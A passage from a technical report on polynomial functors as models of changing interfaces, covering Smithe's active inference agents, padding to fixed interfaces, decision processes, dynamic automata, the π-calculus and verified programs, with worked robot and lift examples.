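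The older theory is more general in one respect. A map of polynomial trees matches each exchange on one side with exactly one exchange on the other, whereas Hancock and Hyvernat's general simulations let one high-level command trigger any finite number of low-level ones, or none. Most software works this second way. Saving a single file, for example, can take many separate writes to a disk.

Interaction structures are a form of indexed container. Altenkirch, Ghani and colleagues (2014), in *Indexed Containers*, trace the idea to a 1989 paper by Kent Petersson and Dan Synek. Unlike an ordinary container, an indexed container has a separate set of shapes for each index, and each slot carries an index that determines what kind of data fits there. *Monoid Structures on Indexed Containers* (2025) describes indexed containers as essentially a notational variant of polynomials in a more general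 sense. In this notation, we can use one variable for each stage of the robot and write every direction as the variable of the stage it leads to:

- one camera: y₁⁴ + y₁ + y₁y₂;
- two cameras: y₂¹⁶ + y₂.

The term y₁y₂ represents "fit", with "fail" leading back to stage one and "ok" leading to stage two. If we replace both variables with y and add the two lines, we get the one-variable sum from before and lose the rule that determines which stage comes next.

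Altenkirch and colleagues carry out this kind of reduction for trees without infinite branches. They start with ordinary trees over the sum of all shapes, in which every node stores its own index. They then label each tree twice, first with the index stored at each node and then with the index that the parent's slot requires. A tree is valid if the two labelings agree. A robot's behaviour that shows "two, open" right after the exchange (one, open, door) is invalid because the node stores stage two where its parent requires stage one. The construction needs no principles beyond those for ordinary trees, and Altenkirch and colleagues indicate that a similar one works for infinite trees. *Non-wellfounded trees in Homotopy Type Theory* (2015) separately proves that the infinite trees over any indexed container exist and are unique.

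### Session types

Spivak notes that the login example resembles session types, which programmers use to check that two programs follow the same communication protocol. The session type `?int. !bool. end` describes one end of a channel that receives an integer, sends a Boolean and then stops. The program at the other end must follow the dual type, which swaps sending and receiving.

Keizer, Basold and Pérez (2020), in *Session Coalgebras*, treat the stages of a protocol as states of a coalgebra for a polynomial functor. Their example is a server that multiplies two integers, negates a Boolean or quits, as the client chooses. If the client chooses multiplication, it sends two integers and receives one, and then the server offers all three options again. A client that multiplies only once and then quits can also use this server. To check whether one protocol can stand in for another, they look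 for a relation between the two protocols' states that every permitted step preserves. They prove that an algorithm can decide this when each protocol has finitely many reachable states. The same method can decide whether a map exists between two polynomial trees with finitely many stages and finite interfaces.

Each step of a polynomial tree consists of one output and one input, while a session type can have several messages in a row in the same direction. In the session types of Keizer and colleagues, the next stage can depend on which option a participant chooses but not on the value of an integer they send. A polynomial tree can branch on any value, as when the stem cell reacts to a high level of a signal.

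A channel's session type can also describe a message that hands over a second channel, along with the protocol for using it. A program that receives such a message can communicate with a party it had no access to before, which is another way for an interface to grow during a run.

### Interfaces listed in advance

A polynomial tree likewise contains every interface that any run could reach and the exchanges that lead to it. The robot can gain a second camera because the modeller put the two-camera interface on the branch (fit, ok) before the first step. If someone later invents a camera that distinguishes five images, no branch of this tree leads to an interface with that camera.

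If U contains infinite sizes, a single tree can have a position for every polynomial with finitely many positions and directions, and showing such a position can lead to the corresponding interface. A system on this tree could therefore request any finite interface. It still could not change which exchange leads to which interface, because the tree fixes that for every possible history.

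## How is an agent with beliefs and a policy built on such an interface?

None of the systems so far has a goal. The eyelid robot closes its lid after a glare because its table has an entry for that case, and it would do so even if the dark were worse for it. An agent in the fuller sense has beliefs about its surroundings and a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. Smithe has proposed several ways to build such agents on polynomial interfaces, all within active inference.

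### Beliefs, surprise and free energy

An active inference agent has a generative model, a probabilistic model of how its observations arise. In the simplest case, the model consists of a prior, which is a distribution over hidden states, and a likelihood, which gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state. When an observation y arrives, Bayes' rule turns the prior into an exact posterior. Computing that posterior is often too expensive, so the agent uses an approximate one, q, and tries to lower its free energy:

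F(y) = D(q, exact posterior) − log P(y).

D is the relative entropy, which is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. P(y) is the probability of the observation under the model, so −log P(y) is large when the observation is surprising. The agent can lower the first term through perception, by improving q, and the second through action, by bringing about observations that are probable under its model.

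A goal therefore takes the form of a strong belief. Suppose a system expects a temperature of 20 degrees and its sensor reads 22. If the prior and the sensor both have a variance of 1, the system revises its estimate to 21. If the prior has a variance of only 0.01, the estimate moves only to 20.02, and the system has to go somewhere cooler to remove the rest of the discrepancy. In *Polynomial Life*, Smithe proposes this as a simple model of homeostasis, the way an organism keeps quantities such as its temperature in range. He warns against making the prior perfectly certain, because the system would then never update its beliefs and would act regardless of the actual temperature.

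### Bodies as polynomials

In *Polynomial Life*, positions are bodily configurations and directions are sensations. For example, when a hedgehog rolls into a ball, it changes its position, and nothing can touch its belly any more. Smithe uses the term "sensorium" for the set of all pairs of a configuration and a sensation possible in it.

The body contains a statistical game, which pairs a rule for predicting observations and updating beliefs with a score for how well the rule does in its context. The game predicts whole elements of the sensorium, so the robot uses its model to predict the state of its own lid as well as the image. To act, the robot draws a configuration from this prediction and adopts it. The conference slides *Polynomial Life and the Structure of Adaptive Systems* (Smithe, 2021) list four ways for such a system to do better: update its beliefs, revise its model, change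 its own shape, or couple with part of the world and change that part's shape.

Treating the body's configuration as something to predict can lead the robot to take its own choices as evidence about the world. Suppose the robot thinks the room is equally likely to be dim or bright, and its model gives a closed lid a probability of 0.1 in a dim room and 0.8 in a bright one. It then closes its lid with probability 0.45. If it does, exact Bayesian updating on the pair (closed, tick) raises its belief in a bright room from 0.5 to 0.89, even though it has received no information from the room. To avoid this, a modeller would have to separate the configurations the robot chose from those the world imposed on it, which the definition of a game over a polynomial doesn't do.

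The paper's central definition is the active inference doctrine, which assigns a dynamical system to every statistical game over every polynomial, in a way that respects the wiring between interfaces. For example, a modeller should get the same result by combining the employees' games into one for the whole corporation and turning that into a dynamical system, or by turning each employee's game into a dynamical system and then combining the systems. Smithe states that such a doctrine exists for models with Gaussian noise, but only outlines what a proof would have to check. These models relate finite-dimensional Euclidean spaces, such as spaces of real-valued measurements, so the result doesn't cover the eyelid robot, whose sensorium has five separate elements.

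The biological applications are sketches. In the sketch of morphogenesis, the process by which an organism takes shape, each cell expects the signals it would receive in its proper place, and the cells move until they receive them. Smithe also considers autopoiesis, in which a system maintains itself, but leaves open how to write "maintain my morphology" as a prior, since the statement refers to the system that holds the prior.

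### Inference on fixed interfaces

Smithe's next papers worked out the dynamics in more detail but used simpler interfaces for inference. Smithe (2022), in *Open Dynamical Systems as Coalgebras for Polynomial Functors, with Application to Predictive Processing*, allows lenses to choose directions at random. This weakens the theorem that relates the parallel product to the internal hom. Lenses from p ⊗ q to r now correspond to lenses from p to [q, r] only if the random inputs to p and q are uncorrelated. For example, a lens from p ⊗ q to r that sends the result of a single coin toss to both systems has no counterpart among the lenses from p to [q, r].

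Predictive processing is the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects itself using the errors. Smithe's version stores an estimate and adjusts it a little at each step to lower an approximation to the free energy. With the earlier prior of 20 degrees, a reading of 22, variances of 1 and a step size of 0.1, the mean estimate goes from 20 to 20.2, then to 20.36, and approaches 21.

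The interfaces in this construction are all monomials, so the system accepts the same inputs whatever it predicts. *Compositional Active Inference II* (2022) also restricts inference to monomials and leaves other polynomials for later work. In his thesis, *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Account of the Bayesian Brain*, Smithe calls the resulting theory "inherently perceptual". He expects a theory of action to use models that predict an action together with a sensation available under that action, as in *Polynomial Life*.

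In the thesis, Smithe also asks what kind of mathematical object a plan is. Active inference usually encodes an agent's plan in its prior. Smithe finds this unnecessarily crude, because a plan depends on the agent's goals and on the expected results of many possible courses of action. He suggests in a footnote that a policy resembles a probability distribution over what this report calls behaviour trees.

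### A model of the world and a controller

In *Structured Active Inference*, Smithe divides the agent into two systems, a generative model of the agent's surroundings on an interface p and a controller that chooses the agent's actions. Because the model represents the surroundings, the roles of positions and directions are reversed, so the model's positions are what the agent observes and its directions are the agent's actions.

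| System | Position | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Body in *Polynomial Life* | the body's configuration | a sensation |
| Generative model on p | an observation | an action |
| Controller on [p, y] | an action for each possible observation | the observation that occurred |

A generative model on p is a system whose update returns a probability distribution over next states, as in Smithe's earlier work on random systems. Its states are the hidden states of the world, and the model can also include a prior over them.

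The agent has to run this model forward to predict the results of its actions, so the model and the controller must together form a closed system. The controller therefore has the interface [p, y], and the evaluation map from [p, y] ⊗ p to y connects any controller to any model on p without further wiring.

Take p = y⁴ + y, the polynomial of the eyelid robot, but now let it describe a lift that a robot wants to use:

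p = {ready}y^{floor 1, floor 2, floor 3, floor 4} + {moving}y^{wait}.

The robot sees a light that shows "ready" or "moving". When the lift is ready, the robot can press one of four buttons, and when the lift is moving, the robot can only wait. The controller's interface is [p, y] = 4y². Each of its four positions specifies which button to press if the light shows "ready", and to wait if it shows "moving". Its two directions are the two possible signals from the light. Because a position specifies an action for each signal, the robot's action can depend on the current signal even though the controller outputs its position before receiving that signal.

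Definition A1 of the paper puts the two parts together. An agent with interface p and state space S consists of

- a generative model on p with states S;
- a deterministic Moore machine on [p, y] whose states are the probability distributions over S.

The second machine's state is the agent's belief about the hidden state. Its readout is the policy, which chooses an action from the belief and the observation. Its update is inference, which turns the old belief and the observation into a new belief. Smithe checks that for a fixed interface Oy^A, with observations O and actions A, this has the same components as a standard active inference agent.

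### A lift that may be stuck

Suppose the lift has three hidden states: ready, travelling and stuck. The last two both show "moving". After the robot presses a button, the lift travels with probability 0.9 and gets stuck with probability 0.1. At each step, a travelling lift arrives with probability 0.5, and a stuck lift stays stuck. The robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule.

| Times the robot has seen "moving" since pressing | Belief that the lift is stuck |
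|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.64 |

On this interface, the robot's belief can't affect its action while the light shows "moving", because it can only wait. If the lift has an alarm that works between floors, the second term becomes {moving}y^{wait, alarm}, and the controller's interface becomes 8y². The robot can then follow a policy of raising the alarm once its probability that the lift is stuck exceeds 1/2, which happens the fifth time it sees "moving".

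Active inference agents choose actions that minimize expected free energy, the free energy they predict for the future. Smithe names this criterion in the text, but Definition A1 specifies only the types of the functions involved, so a controller that always presses the same button and never changes its belief also satisfies the definition.

The definition rules out observations at which the agent has no action. If the robot could not even wait while the lift was moving, p would be y⁴ + 1. There is no lens from this polynomial to y, so [p, y] has no positions and no controller can run on it. Adding an idle action avoids this.

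### The controller's interface is always fixed

In the lift example, the controller accepts either light at each of its four positions. For any polynomial p, a direction of [p, y] is a position of p, so the controller accepts the same observations at every position, and its interface is always a monomial. In Definition A1, the available actions can depend on the current observation, but the possible observations can't depend on the last action.

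Smithe's own example of closed eyes needs the second kind of dependence, but the eyelid robot's interface, y⁴ + y, is not [p, y] for any p. To fit the robot into Definition A1, a modeller can list five observations (wall, door, person, glare and dark) and allow the actions "open" and "close" at each. The model's interface is then 5y², and the controller's is 2⁵y⁵ = 32y⁵. Both interfaces still allow the robot to see a door after it closes its lid. Only the model's update rules this out, by giving "dark" a probability of 1 after "close". A standard model with fixed sets can be repaired in the same way, by adding a blank observation.

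A polynomial tree could put this rule back into the interface, because an exchange that ends with "close" can select a next interface whose only observation is "dark". Smithe's paper predates polynomial trees, and each of its models uses a single polynomial.

### Noisy observations

In Smithe's generative models, each hidden state determines the observation. Standard models instead use a random likelihood, because sensors make errors. Smithe explains that randomness would cause a problem for the update, which takes a state and an action allowed at that state's observation. If a travelling lift sometimes showed "ready", the state alone would not determine whether the robot could press a button. This problem does not arise on a fixed interface, where the same actions are always available.

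Smithe restores the noise by making the observation part of the state. A state is now a pair (s, i) of a hidden state s and the current observation i, and the output function returns i. The update draws a new hidden state and a new observation at random. For the lift without an alarm, the modeller must now supply 15 distributions for the hidden state instead of 6. There are three hidden states, and in each the light could show "ready", which allows four actions, or "moving", which allows one. The modeller must therefore decide what happens if the robot presses a button while a travelling lift shows "ready".

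In Smithe's formula, the likelihood uses the old hidden state, so the light lags one step behind. To make it show the current state, a modeller can draw the new hidden state first and then draw the observation from it. Smithe also suggests keeping the likelihood as a separate part of the definition, but the update he writes for that version takes only an observation and an action, so the next hidden state could not depend on the current one.

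### Policies that a program can check

In standard active inference, a policy is often a sequence of actions, and any sequence is valid. On a polynomial interface, only some sequences are valid. Smithe compares checking whether a sequence is valid to type-checking, in which a compiler rejects a program that passes the wrong kind of data to a function.

The robot on a 7 × 7 grid shows how much this can exclude. We can treat its squares as observations and its moves as actions. In a corner, the robot can stay, move to either of two neighbouring edge squares, or move to an inner square. These four options lead to squares that allow 4, 6, 6 and 9 moves, so there are 25 valid two-move sequences from the corner. If the robot could try all nine moves everywhere, there would be 81.

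A program can check these sequences because each move leads to a known square. The polynomial lists the directions at each position but not where they lead. Smithe gets that information from a category whose objects are the positions and whose arrows are the directions. A policy is then a sequence of arrows, each starting where the previous one ends.

This check doesn't work for a fixed sequence if actions have random results. After a wait, the lift may be ready or still moving, and no single next action is valid in both cases. The policy in Definition A1 avoids this problem by assigning an allowed action to every possible observation. For sequences and policies alike, type-checking shows only that the interface permits an action, not that the action is wise or safe. Smithe hopes to express goals and safety constraints as logical statements about systems and check policies against them, but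 he works out only a basic example, in which the extra information about a model is its prior.

He also expects polynomials to suit agents that use software. For example, he encodes a calculator's operations as {+, ×}y² + {−}y + ℝ, where each exponent is the number of arguments an operation takes and every real number is an operation with no arguments. But he points out that a machine that accepts any calculator expression and returns a number still has a monomial interface. The interface would vary only for a richer language with several types of output.

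### Agents that manage other agents

For an agent that manages others, Smithe replaces p with the internal hom [q, p], where q is the parallel product of the subordinates' interfaces and p is the interface of the whole group. The manager has a generative model on [q, p] and a controller on [p, q]. If there are no subordinates, q is y and the definition reduces to Definition A1.

Smithe works through a manager with two subordinates on fixed interfaces. We can picture it as the driver of a car, with one subordinate that steers and one that controls the speed. Only the manager receives the camera image. A decision involves four steps:

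1. The manager uses its beliefs and the image to produce a lane position for the first subordinate and a speed for the second.
2. The subordinates update their beliefs and choose a steering angle and an acceleration.
3. The manager uses these choices, the image and its own beliefs to choose a command for the car.
4. The manager updates its beliefs from the image and the subordinates' choices.

The generative models pass information the other way. The subordinates' models predict a lane position and a speed, and the manager's model uses these to predict an image. The manager's model also translates a command for the car into a steering angle and an acceleration, which the subordinates' models take as inputs. From outside, the group looks like one agent that receives images and issues commands. Smithe says a program could in principle assemble such groups automatically, to any depth. He adds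 that existing hierarchical models in active inference are a special case, but leaves the details to the reader.

A group made up of a manager and a subordinate doesn't strictly satisfy the definition of an agent, which requires the controller to hold one probability distribution over the agent's hidden states. If the manager has hidden states S and the subordinate has hidden states T, the group's hidden states are the pairs in S × T, but its controller holds one belief about S and another about T. With two states in each set, the two separate beliefs take two numbers to specify, while a belief about the four pairs takes three. The third number describes correlation, such as a belief that the camera is dirty exactly when the road is wet. A looser definition could allow a controller to hold several separate beliefs.

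### Agents that change their own structure

Smithe says his framework answers his question about getting on a bicycle, because agents can act on their own structure. An appendix gives two constructions to support this. The first is a category called ∫Gen, whose objects are generative models paired with their interfaces. An arrow from a model on p to a model on p′ consists of a lens from p to p′ and a map from the old hidden states to the new ones, and the two models must make matching predictions.

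The second construction is an interface for a "meta-agent":

Σ p(1) y^{arrows out of (p, S, ϑ)}, with one summand for each object (p, S, ϑ) of ∫Gen.

Here ϑ stands for the functions that make up the model. A position consists of a whole model and one observation on that model's interface. A direction is an arrow to a model and represents a change of structure. A policy for the meta-agent would be a sequence of such changes.

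Smithe doesn't construct the meta-agent itself. He gives no generative model, controller or free energy for this interface, and no worked example. He writes that "one might imagine" such an agent would look for the structure that best explains its observations. He also says a similar construction should work for managers, but doesn't develop it.

The interface also needs a restriction to be a polynomial. A polynomial's positions must form a set, but the sum ranges over all interfaces and all sets of hidden states, which are too many to form one. A modeller could limit the sizes of the sets, as Spivak does for polynomial trees.

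The bicycle poses a more serious problem. Suppose a walker has the interface {road}y^{step, stop} and a cyclist has {road}y^{pedal, brake, steer}. A lens from the first to the second sends each of the cyclist's actions back to one of the walker's, so there are 2³ = 8 lenses. If a lens sends "steer" to "step", the matching condition requires the cyclist's model to predict the same result for steering that the walker's model predicted for stepping, in any state carried over from walking. The cyclist's model may have other states where steering does something new, but in that model no action leads to them from a carried-over state.

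An arrow from the cyclist's model to the walker's avoids this problem because it can translate "step" into "pedal" and "stop" into "brake" and leave "steer" unused. This arrow describes getting off the bicycle. To get on, the agent would have to follow such an arrow backwards, but the meta-agent's interface contains only forward arrows.

The 2024 paper is an extended abstract, in which Smithe wrote that a full paper would follow soon. As of December 2026, neither the full paper nor an implementation of these agents appears to have come out.

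## Could a fixed interface or an older formalism do the same work?

We can model a system with a changing interface as an ordinary Moore machine by collecting every input it ever accepts into one set A, letting it accept all of A at every step, and having it ignore whatever does not apply. A sceptic can therefore object that polynomial functors are unnecessary. *Dynamic Input/Output Automata* (Attie and Lynch, 2016) describes an earlier model that took this approach to transactions that a program creates while it runs. In that model, all the transactions existed from the start, and a "create" action only activated them. Smithe's agents also support the objection, because their controllers have a fixed interface whatever polynomial describes the world.

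### When padding works

To pad a polynomial p, we keep its positions and replace all its direction sets with the single set A, which gives the interface p(1)y^A. To move a system from p to this interface, we compose it with a lens from p to p(1)y^A that leaves positions unchanged. For each position i, the backward part of the lens is a function from A to p[i] that translates each input in A into one the system accepts at i. Each function should reach every direction in p[i], since otherwise the padded system could no longer receive some of its original inputs.

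For the eyelid robot, with p = y⁴ + y, we can let A be the set of four images. Each image stands for itself when the lid is open, and all four stand for the tick when it is closed. Of the 4⁴ = 256 lenses from y⁴ + y to 2y⁴ that keep the positions, 24 let the open eye receive all four images. The same method works for any polynomial whose direction sets are all nonempty, provided A is at least as large as each of them.

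If the robot has a third position, "off", at which it accepts nothing, its polynomial is y⁴ + y + 1. Padding it requires a function from A to the empty set, which exists only if A is empty. The padded interface is then 3y⁰, which accepts nothing at any position, so the robot can never leave its first state. For the same reason, we cannot pad the automaton that halts when it accepts a word.

The sceptic can get around this by adding a dummy input. If the robot accepts a tick when it is off, its polynomial becomes y⁴ + 2y, which pads to 3y⁴. This changes the robot rather than just translating it, because the designer has to add a transition that keeps it off. It also affects systems running in parallel with the robot, which stop if it halts but can continue if it idles. Continuing may be better if one robot in a factory breaks down, but not if the halt is supposed to end the run.

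We can pad any polynomial if we add a dummy input at every position. Inputs that apply at a position keep their meaning, and all others are treated as the dummy, which leaves the state unchanged. The reader then literally ignores inputs that don't apply, which can differ from what the first kind of padding does. Suppose a user sends the file reader a new range while it is busy. If we pad the reader's polynomial without a dummy, the reader takes the range to mean "advance". With a dummy, it stays where it is. The fixed-interface reader that Niu and Spivak built first abandons the old range and jumps to the new one. The sceptic has to choose among these three responses, but the polynomial interface requires no choice because it doesn't accept a range while the reader is busy.

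Here is how padding without a dummy input works for several of the textbook's examples. H is the set of heights, P the set of finger pressures, G the set of gizmos, W the set of widgets, and F the set of forces.

| System | Polynomial | Fixed input set | Effect of the extra input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalk | {out}Hy^P + {in}Hy^(HP) | H × P | loose chalk receives the hand's height and ignores it |
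| Company | {1}y^G + {2}y^W | G × W | the company receives both goods and discards one |
| Box on a bond | Fy^(F×F) + {snapped}y^F | F × F | a snapped box ignores its neighbour's force |
| File reader | 256y¹⁵ + 256y | the 15 ranges | a busy reader treats any range as "advance" |
| Coin jar | {open}y⁴ + {closed}y⁰ | none | – |

The company's input set has to be G × W. If it were the disjoint sum G + W, a company that wants gizmos could receive a widget, and the lens would have to turn that widget into some arbitrary gizmo.

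### What padding preserves and what it loses

Padding preserves behaviour, and we can check this by undoing it. There is a lens from 2y⁴ back to y⁴ + y that keeps the positions and picks one image, say the wall, to stand for the tick when the lid is closed. If we pad a robot and then apply this lens, a tick becomes a wall and then a tick again, so we recover the original robot. Padding therefore cannot make distinguishable states look alike, and since every padded input has the effect of some original one, it cannot make indistinguishable states look different.

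In the other order, the round trip starts with a robot on 2y⁴ and changes its behaviour only if it reacts to images with its eyes closed. The polynomial for the changing interface rules out such robots.

Padding loses the guarantee that nobody sends an invalid input. No rule of composition stops a program connected to the padded file reader from sending it a range at any time. Whoever builds the surroundings also has to make choices that have no effect. For the padded eyelid robot, they must select an image even for the closed eye, which raises the number of ways to close off the robot from four to 16.

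Padding also removes the record of which inputs count. The polynomials y⁴ + y, y⁴ + y², y⁴ + y³ and 2y⁴ all pad to 2y⁴, so the padded interface does not show how many different inputs can get past a closed lid. The update function does not show this either, since four images may have the same effect because the lid is closed or because the camera behind an open lid is dead.

The sceptic could list the valid inputs at each position in a separate table, but this table would contain the same information as the polynomial, since each row is a direction set. The only remaining disagreement is whether to put the table in the interface, where lenses have to respect it, or in a separate check that the modeller has to remember to run.

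### Decision processes with state-dependent actions

Markov decision processes, the standard model of sequential choice under uncertainty, can already include such a table. A process has a set S of states and, for each state s, a set A(s) of available actions. Each state and available action determine a reward and a probability distribution over next states. The agent sees the current state s and chooses an action from A(s).

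Apart from the rewards, this is a random system on the polynomial

Σ y^A(s), with one term for each state s,

where every state is its own position. A policy that picks one action in each state is a lens from this polynomial to y. For a single process whose state the agent can see, the polynomial is a new notation for something that people already use.

The differences appear when we combine processes. The robot on a 7 × 7 grid has the form of a decision process, with fewer moves available at the edges. Niu and Spivak point out that it is the parallel product of two robots that each move along a line. A line of seven squares has two ends with two moves each and five inner squares with three moves each, and

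(2y² + 5y³) ⊗ (2y² + 5y³) = 4y⁴ + 20y⁶ + 25y⁹.

The right-hand side is the interface of the grid robot. A third factor gives the interface of a robot in a 7 × 7 × 7 cube. This robot has 343 positions and 19³ = 6,859 transitions, though the designer has specified only the 19 transitions of the line robot.

Niu and Spivak treat rewards in the same way. They let the grid robot receive a real number with each move and store these numbers in a list that it doesn't show. This robot is the parallel product of the original one and a separate recorder with the interface y^ℝ. The example covers only the recording of rewards, which arrive from outside with the moves. In a decision process, the reward depends on the state and the action.

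The definition of a decision process includes no operation for combining two processes in parallel. A modeller could add one by pairing the states and taking A(s) × A(t) as the actions, but that is the parallel product of polynomial functors. The modeller would also need rules, which lenses supply, for feeding one process's state into another as an action and for treating the combination as a single process.

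### Automata whose inputs and outputs change

Attie and Lynch's automata are a stronger challenge because they have changing inputs and a theory of composition. Each state has a signature consisting of three disjoint sets of input, output and internal actions. The same action can be an input in one state and an output in another. Each state must have at least one transition for every input in its signature, just as the update function of a dependent dynamical system must cover every direction.

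In this model, the signature depends directly on the state, with no position in between. An outsider still learns of every change, because the record of a run contains the initial inputs and outputs and every later change to them, even those caused by internal actions. Niu and Spivak reach a similar result by requiring the position to determine the inputs.

Automata can also create and destroy other automata. In the main example, a client creates a request agent to buy a plane ticket, and the agent moves from database to database looking for a flight. At each database, its signature allows it to query and buy from that database only. After it reports back to the client, all three of its action sets become empty and it ceases to exist. The client and the databases keep running, unlike the partners of a halted system in a parallel product, because automata act together only on actions whose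 names they share.

Attie and Lynch prove that if we replace a component with one whose possible records are a subset of the old one's, the whole system gains no new records. The theorem needs further conditions for components created during a run, because new behaviour can appear if the new system creates its component when the old system would have created nothing.

They also consider padding a static model with Boolean flags. They grant that this can represent dynamic systems, but argue that for a mobile agent the result would be "contrived and over-complicated". Their objection is about clarity, as is most of the case against padding the eyelid robot.

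Polynomials still have some advantages over these automata. A lens can compute with an output before passing it on, while the automata connect through shared action names, which a modeller can rename. A polynomial also describes an interface separately from any system that has it, so we can ask which systems fit it, whereas a signature is part of one particular automaton.

### Processes that hand over channels

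In the π-calculus, a notation for communicating processes, a process can send the name of a channel over one the recipient already knows, and the recipient can then use the new channel. Attie and Lynch quote Robin Milner, who created the π-calculus, on what location means in it: "your neighbors are those you can talk to".

Suppose a server and a client share a public channel a, and the server wants to set up a private one. We can write the two processes as follows:

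- server: (νc) a⟨c⟩ . c(x) . P
- client: a(z) . z⟨v⟩ . Q

Angle brackets mean sending, round brackets mean receiving, and a dot means "and then". The symbol νc creates a new channel c that no other process knows, and P and Q stand for whatever the processes do afterwards. The two processes interact in two steps:

1. The server sends c along a. The client receives it and puts it in place of z, so the client's next action is now c⟨v⟩.
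2. The client sends v along c, and the server receives it as x.

The client cannot use c before the first step, and afterwards only these two processes can. The calculus also has an operator that makes unlimited copies of a process. A copied server creates a different private channel for each client.

New names complicate the theory. If the client already used the letter c for another channel, we would have to rename one of the two before the first step. *Interaction and observation* (2012) describes scope extrusion, the extension of a private name to a new process, as one of the most difficult parts of the calculus's semantics. To decide whether two processes behave alike, we have to compare the labels of their actions and add conditions about which names are fresh.

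We can imitate the handover with polynomials by using numbers as channels. Each party outputs a channel number and a message, and the interaction pattern delivers a message whenever two channel numbers match. The server keeps a counter in its state and assigns the next number to each new client. The pattern never changes, but it covers infinitely many channels because a polynomial can have infinitely many positions.

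The imitation falls short in two ways. First, a third system could show the number 7 and receive the messages on line 7, so the designer has to prove that no system does this. In the π-calculus, a process that has not received c cannot refer to it. Second, the list of parties is fixed before the first step, so a process that appears later has to be included from the start in a dormant state. The transactions that wait to be woken up use the same method, so here the polynomial model itself relies on padding.

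Attie and Lynch, working with researchers at Nippon Telegraph and Telephone, directly compared changing signatures with channel passing. They wrote a simplified travel agent in their own model and in two of the company's languages, one of which, Nepi, extends the π-calculus with data types. They found their own version cleaner and easier to read, but they were judging their own model, and the other two versions had the advantage of being executable.

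### The reply from composition

Proponents of polynomials reply that the advantage is having one algebra for many cases. Spivak (2023), in *Poly is an unreasonably effective abstraction; Might it relate to healthy systems?*, lists Moore machines, wiring diagrams, databases, type theory and deep learning among its uses, and concludes: "The same notation, techniques, theorems can be reused." For example, the comonoids that describe state systems also describe the layout of a database, whose data form a coalgebra.

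This is a good reason for a mathematician to study polynomials, but it only indirectly helps someone who models a robot. In the same talk, Spivak says that Moore machines and their wiring need only monomials, and he introduces general polynomials for interfaces that change. The reply therefore has to show that composition works better with general polynomials than with padded ones.

Composition alone does not show this, because monomials compose too:

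- By^A ⊗ Dy^C = BDy^(AC);
- By^A ◁ Dy^C = BD^A y^(AC);
- [By^A, Dy^C] = (DA^C)^B y^(BC).

A modeller can place fixed interfaces side by side, run them for several rounds and let their connections change, and each result is still a monomial, which means its interface is fixed. Only sums can produce a changing interface, as when we add y⁴ and y to let a robot choose between an open and a closed lid.

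Unlike a fixed interface, general polynomials keep track of which inputs are valid under composition. When we multiply two line robots, the product has the correct number of moves at each corner, edge and inner square of the grid. If we first pad each line robot to 7y³, the product is 49y⁹, and we have to work out separately which 361 of the 441 combinations of position and move are valid.

In some of the textbook's examples, this bookkeeping adds more work than it saves. One exercise has two robots that always receive each other's location but should receive each other's signals only when they are less than some distance apart, say 1. With a fixed interface, a single rule passes the signals on at short range and otherwise delivers a default signal. With a changing interface, each robot shows a flag, "close" or "far", and accepts signals only when the flag is "close". The following run compares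 the two versions.

| Step | Distance | Fixed version receives | Flag | Version with flag receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | default | far | no signal |
| 1 | 0.8 | signal | far | no signal |
| 2 | 0.8 | signal | close | signal |
| 3 | 1.5 | default | close | default |
| 4 | 1.5 | default | far | no signal |

The version with the flag misses the signal at step 1, because the robot learns only during that step that the other is near. This delay is unavoidable in this design, since a robot shows its position before it receives anything. Niu and Spivak allow for the missed signal in the exercise. At step 3, this version still needs the default signal it was meant to make unnecessary. Like the pattern for the snapping bond, it also needs arbitrary rules for two combinations that should never occur.

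The example of the bond that snaps is also simpler with a fixed interface. If we treat a snapped box as exerting zero force, one rule covers all four combinations of snapped and unsnapped boxes.

Polynomials do better with two bodies that attract each other. Each body outputs its location in the plane and takes as input the other body's location relative to its own. This input can be any nonzero vector, because a body cannot detect anything at its own location. Each body accelerates towards the other at 1/d², where d is the distance between them. Niu and Spivak give the pair the outer interface {go}y + {stop}, which outputs "stop" when the two locations coincide. If the bodies are two units apart and each moves towards the other at one unit per step, they meet after one step and the system halts.

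At "stop" there is no input from outside, so the pattern does not have to give either body an input. With the fixed outer interface 2y, it would have to give each body a nonzero vector to something at distance zero, and no such vector exists. Adding the zero vector to the accepted inputs doesn't help, because the acceleration formula would then divide by zero.

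## Has anything been built or checked with polynomial interfaces?

People have built working software with polynomial functors, but most of it is small, and much of it has a fixed interface. Smithe's typed policies and Spivak's growing image generator have been described but not implemented. Gradient descent and prediction markets were already in practical use before anyone described them with polynomials.

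### Programs that call other programs

A lens can describe a program that implements one function by calling another, but only if it makes exactly one call. Most programs make several calls, or none, and choose each call in light of earlier replies. *Compositional Program Verification with Polynomial Functors in Dependent Type Theory* therefore replaces the lens with a tree of calls. For an interface q and a set C of results, the possible programs form the smallest set T that satisfies

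T ≅ C + q(T).

A program in T either returns a result from C or makes a call to q and continues with another program for each possible reply.

The paper's main example is a module called "fold", which works through a list with the help of two functions, "base" and "step". Choosing suitable helpers turns fold into "append", which puts one list in front of another. To put [a, b] in front of [c], the program makes three calls:

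1. It calls base, which returns [c].
2. It calls step with b, which returns [b, c].
3. It calls step with a, which returns [a, b, c].

A list of n elements takes n + 1 calls, so a single lens cannot describe append.

To verify a program, the programmer adds a precondition on each call's argument and a postcondition on the reply. The proof for fold is by induction on the list and is done once for all choices of helpers. Verifying append then requires proving only two small facts, one about base and one about step. A general theorem combines the proofs the same way the wiring combines the programs. The proofs are in Agda, a programming language whose type checker also checks proofs.

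All the verified examples are of textbook size. Besides append, they are a memory cell whose contents always satisfy a chosen property and a machine that outputs Fibonacci numbers. The machine stores two consecutive Fibonacci numbers (x, y), starting with (0, 1). At each request it outputs x and replaces the pair with (y, x + y), so the outputs are 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on. The proof shows only that every output is a Fibonacci number, which would also be true of a machine that always outputs 1. The specification is the same at every call, so it cannot require the tenth output to be the tenth Fibonacci number.

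The polynomials do contribute something here, because the type of the reply can depend on the call. A memory cell for values in a set S has the interface

y^S + Sy,

where the first term is the call "get", which returns a value, and the second contains a call "put s" for each value s, which returns only an acknowledgment. With a single reply type for all calls, a program that asked for the stored value would also have to handle a bare acknowledgment.

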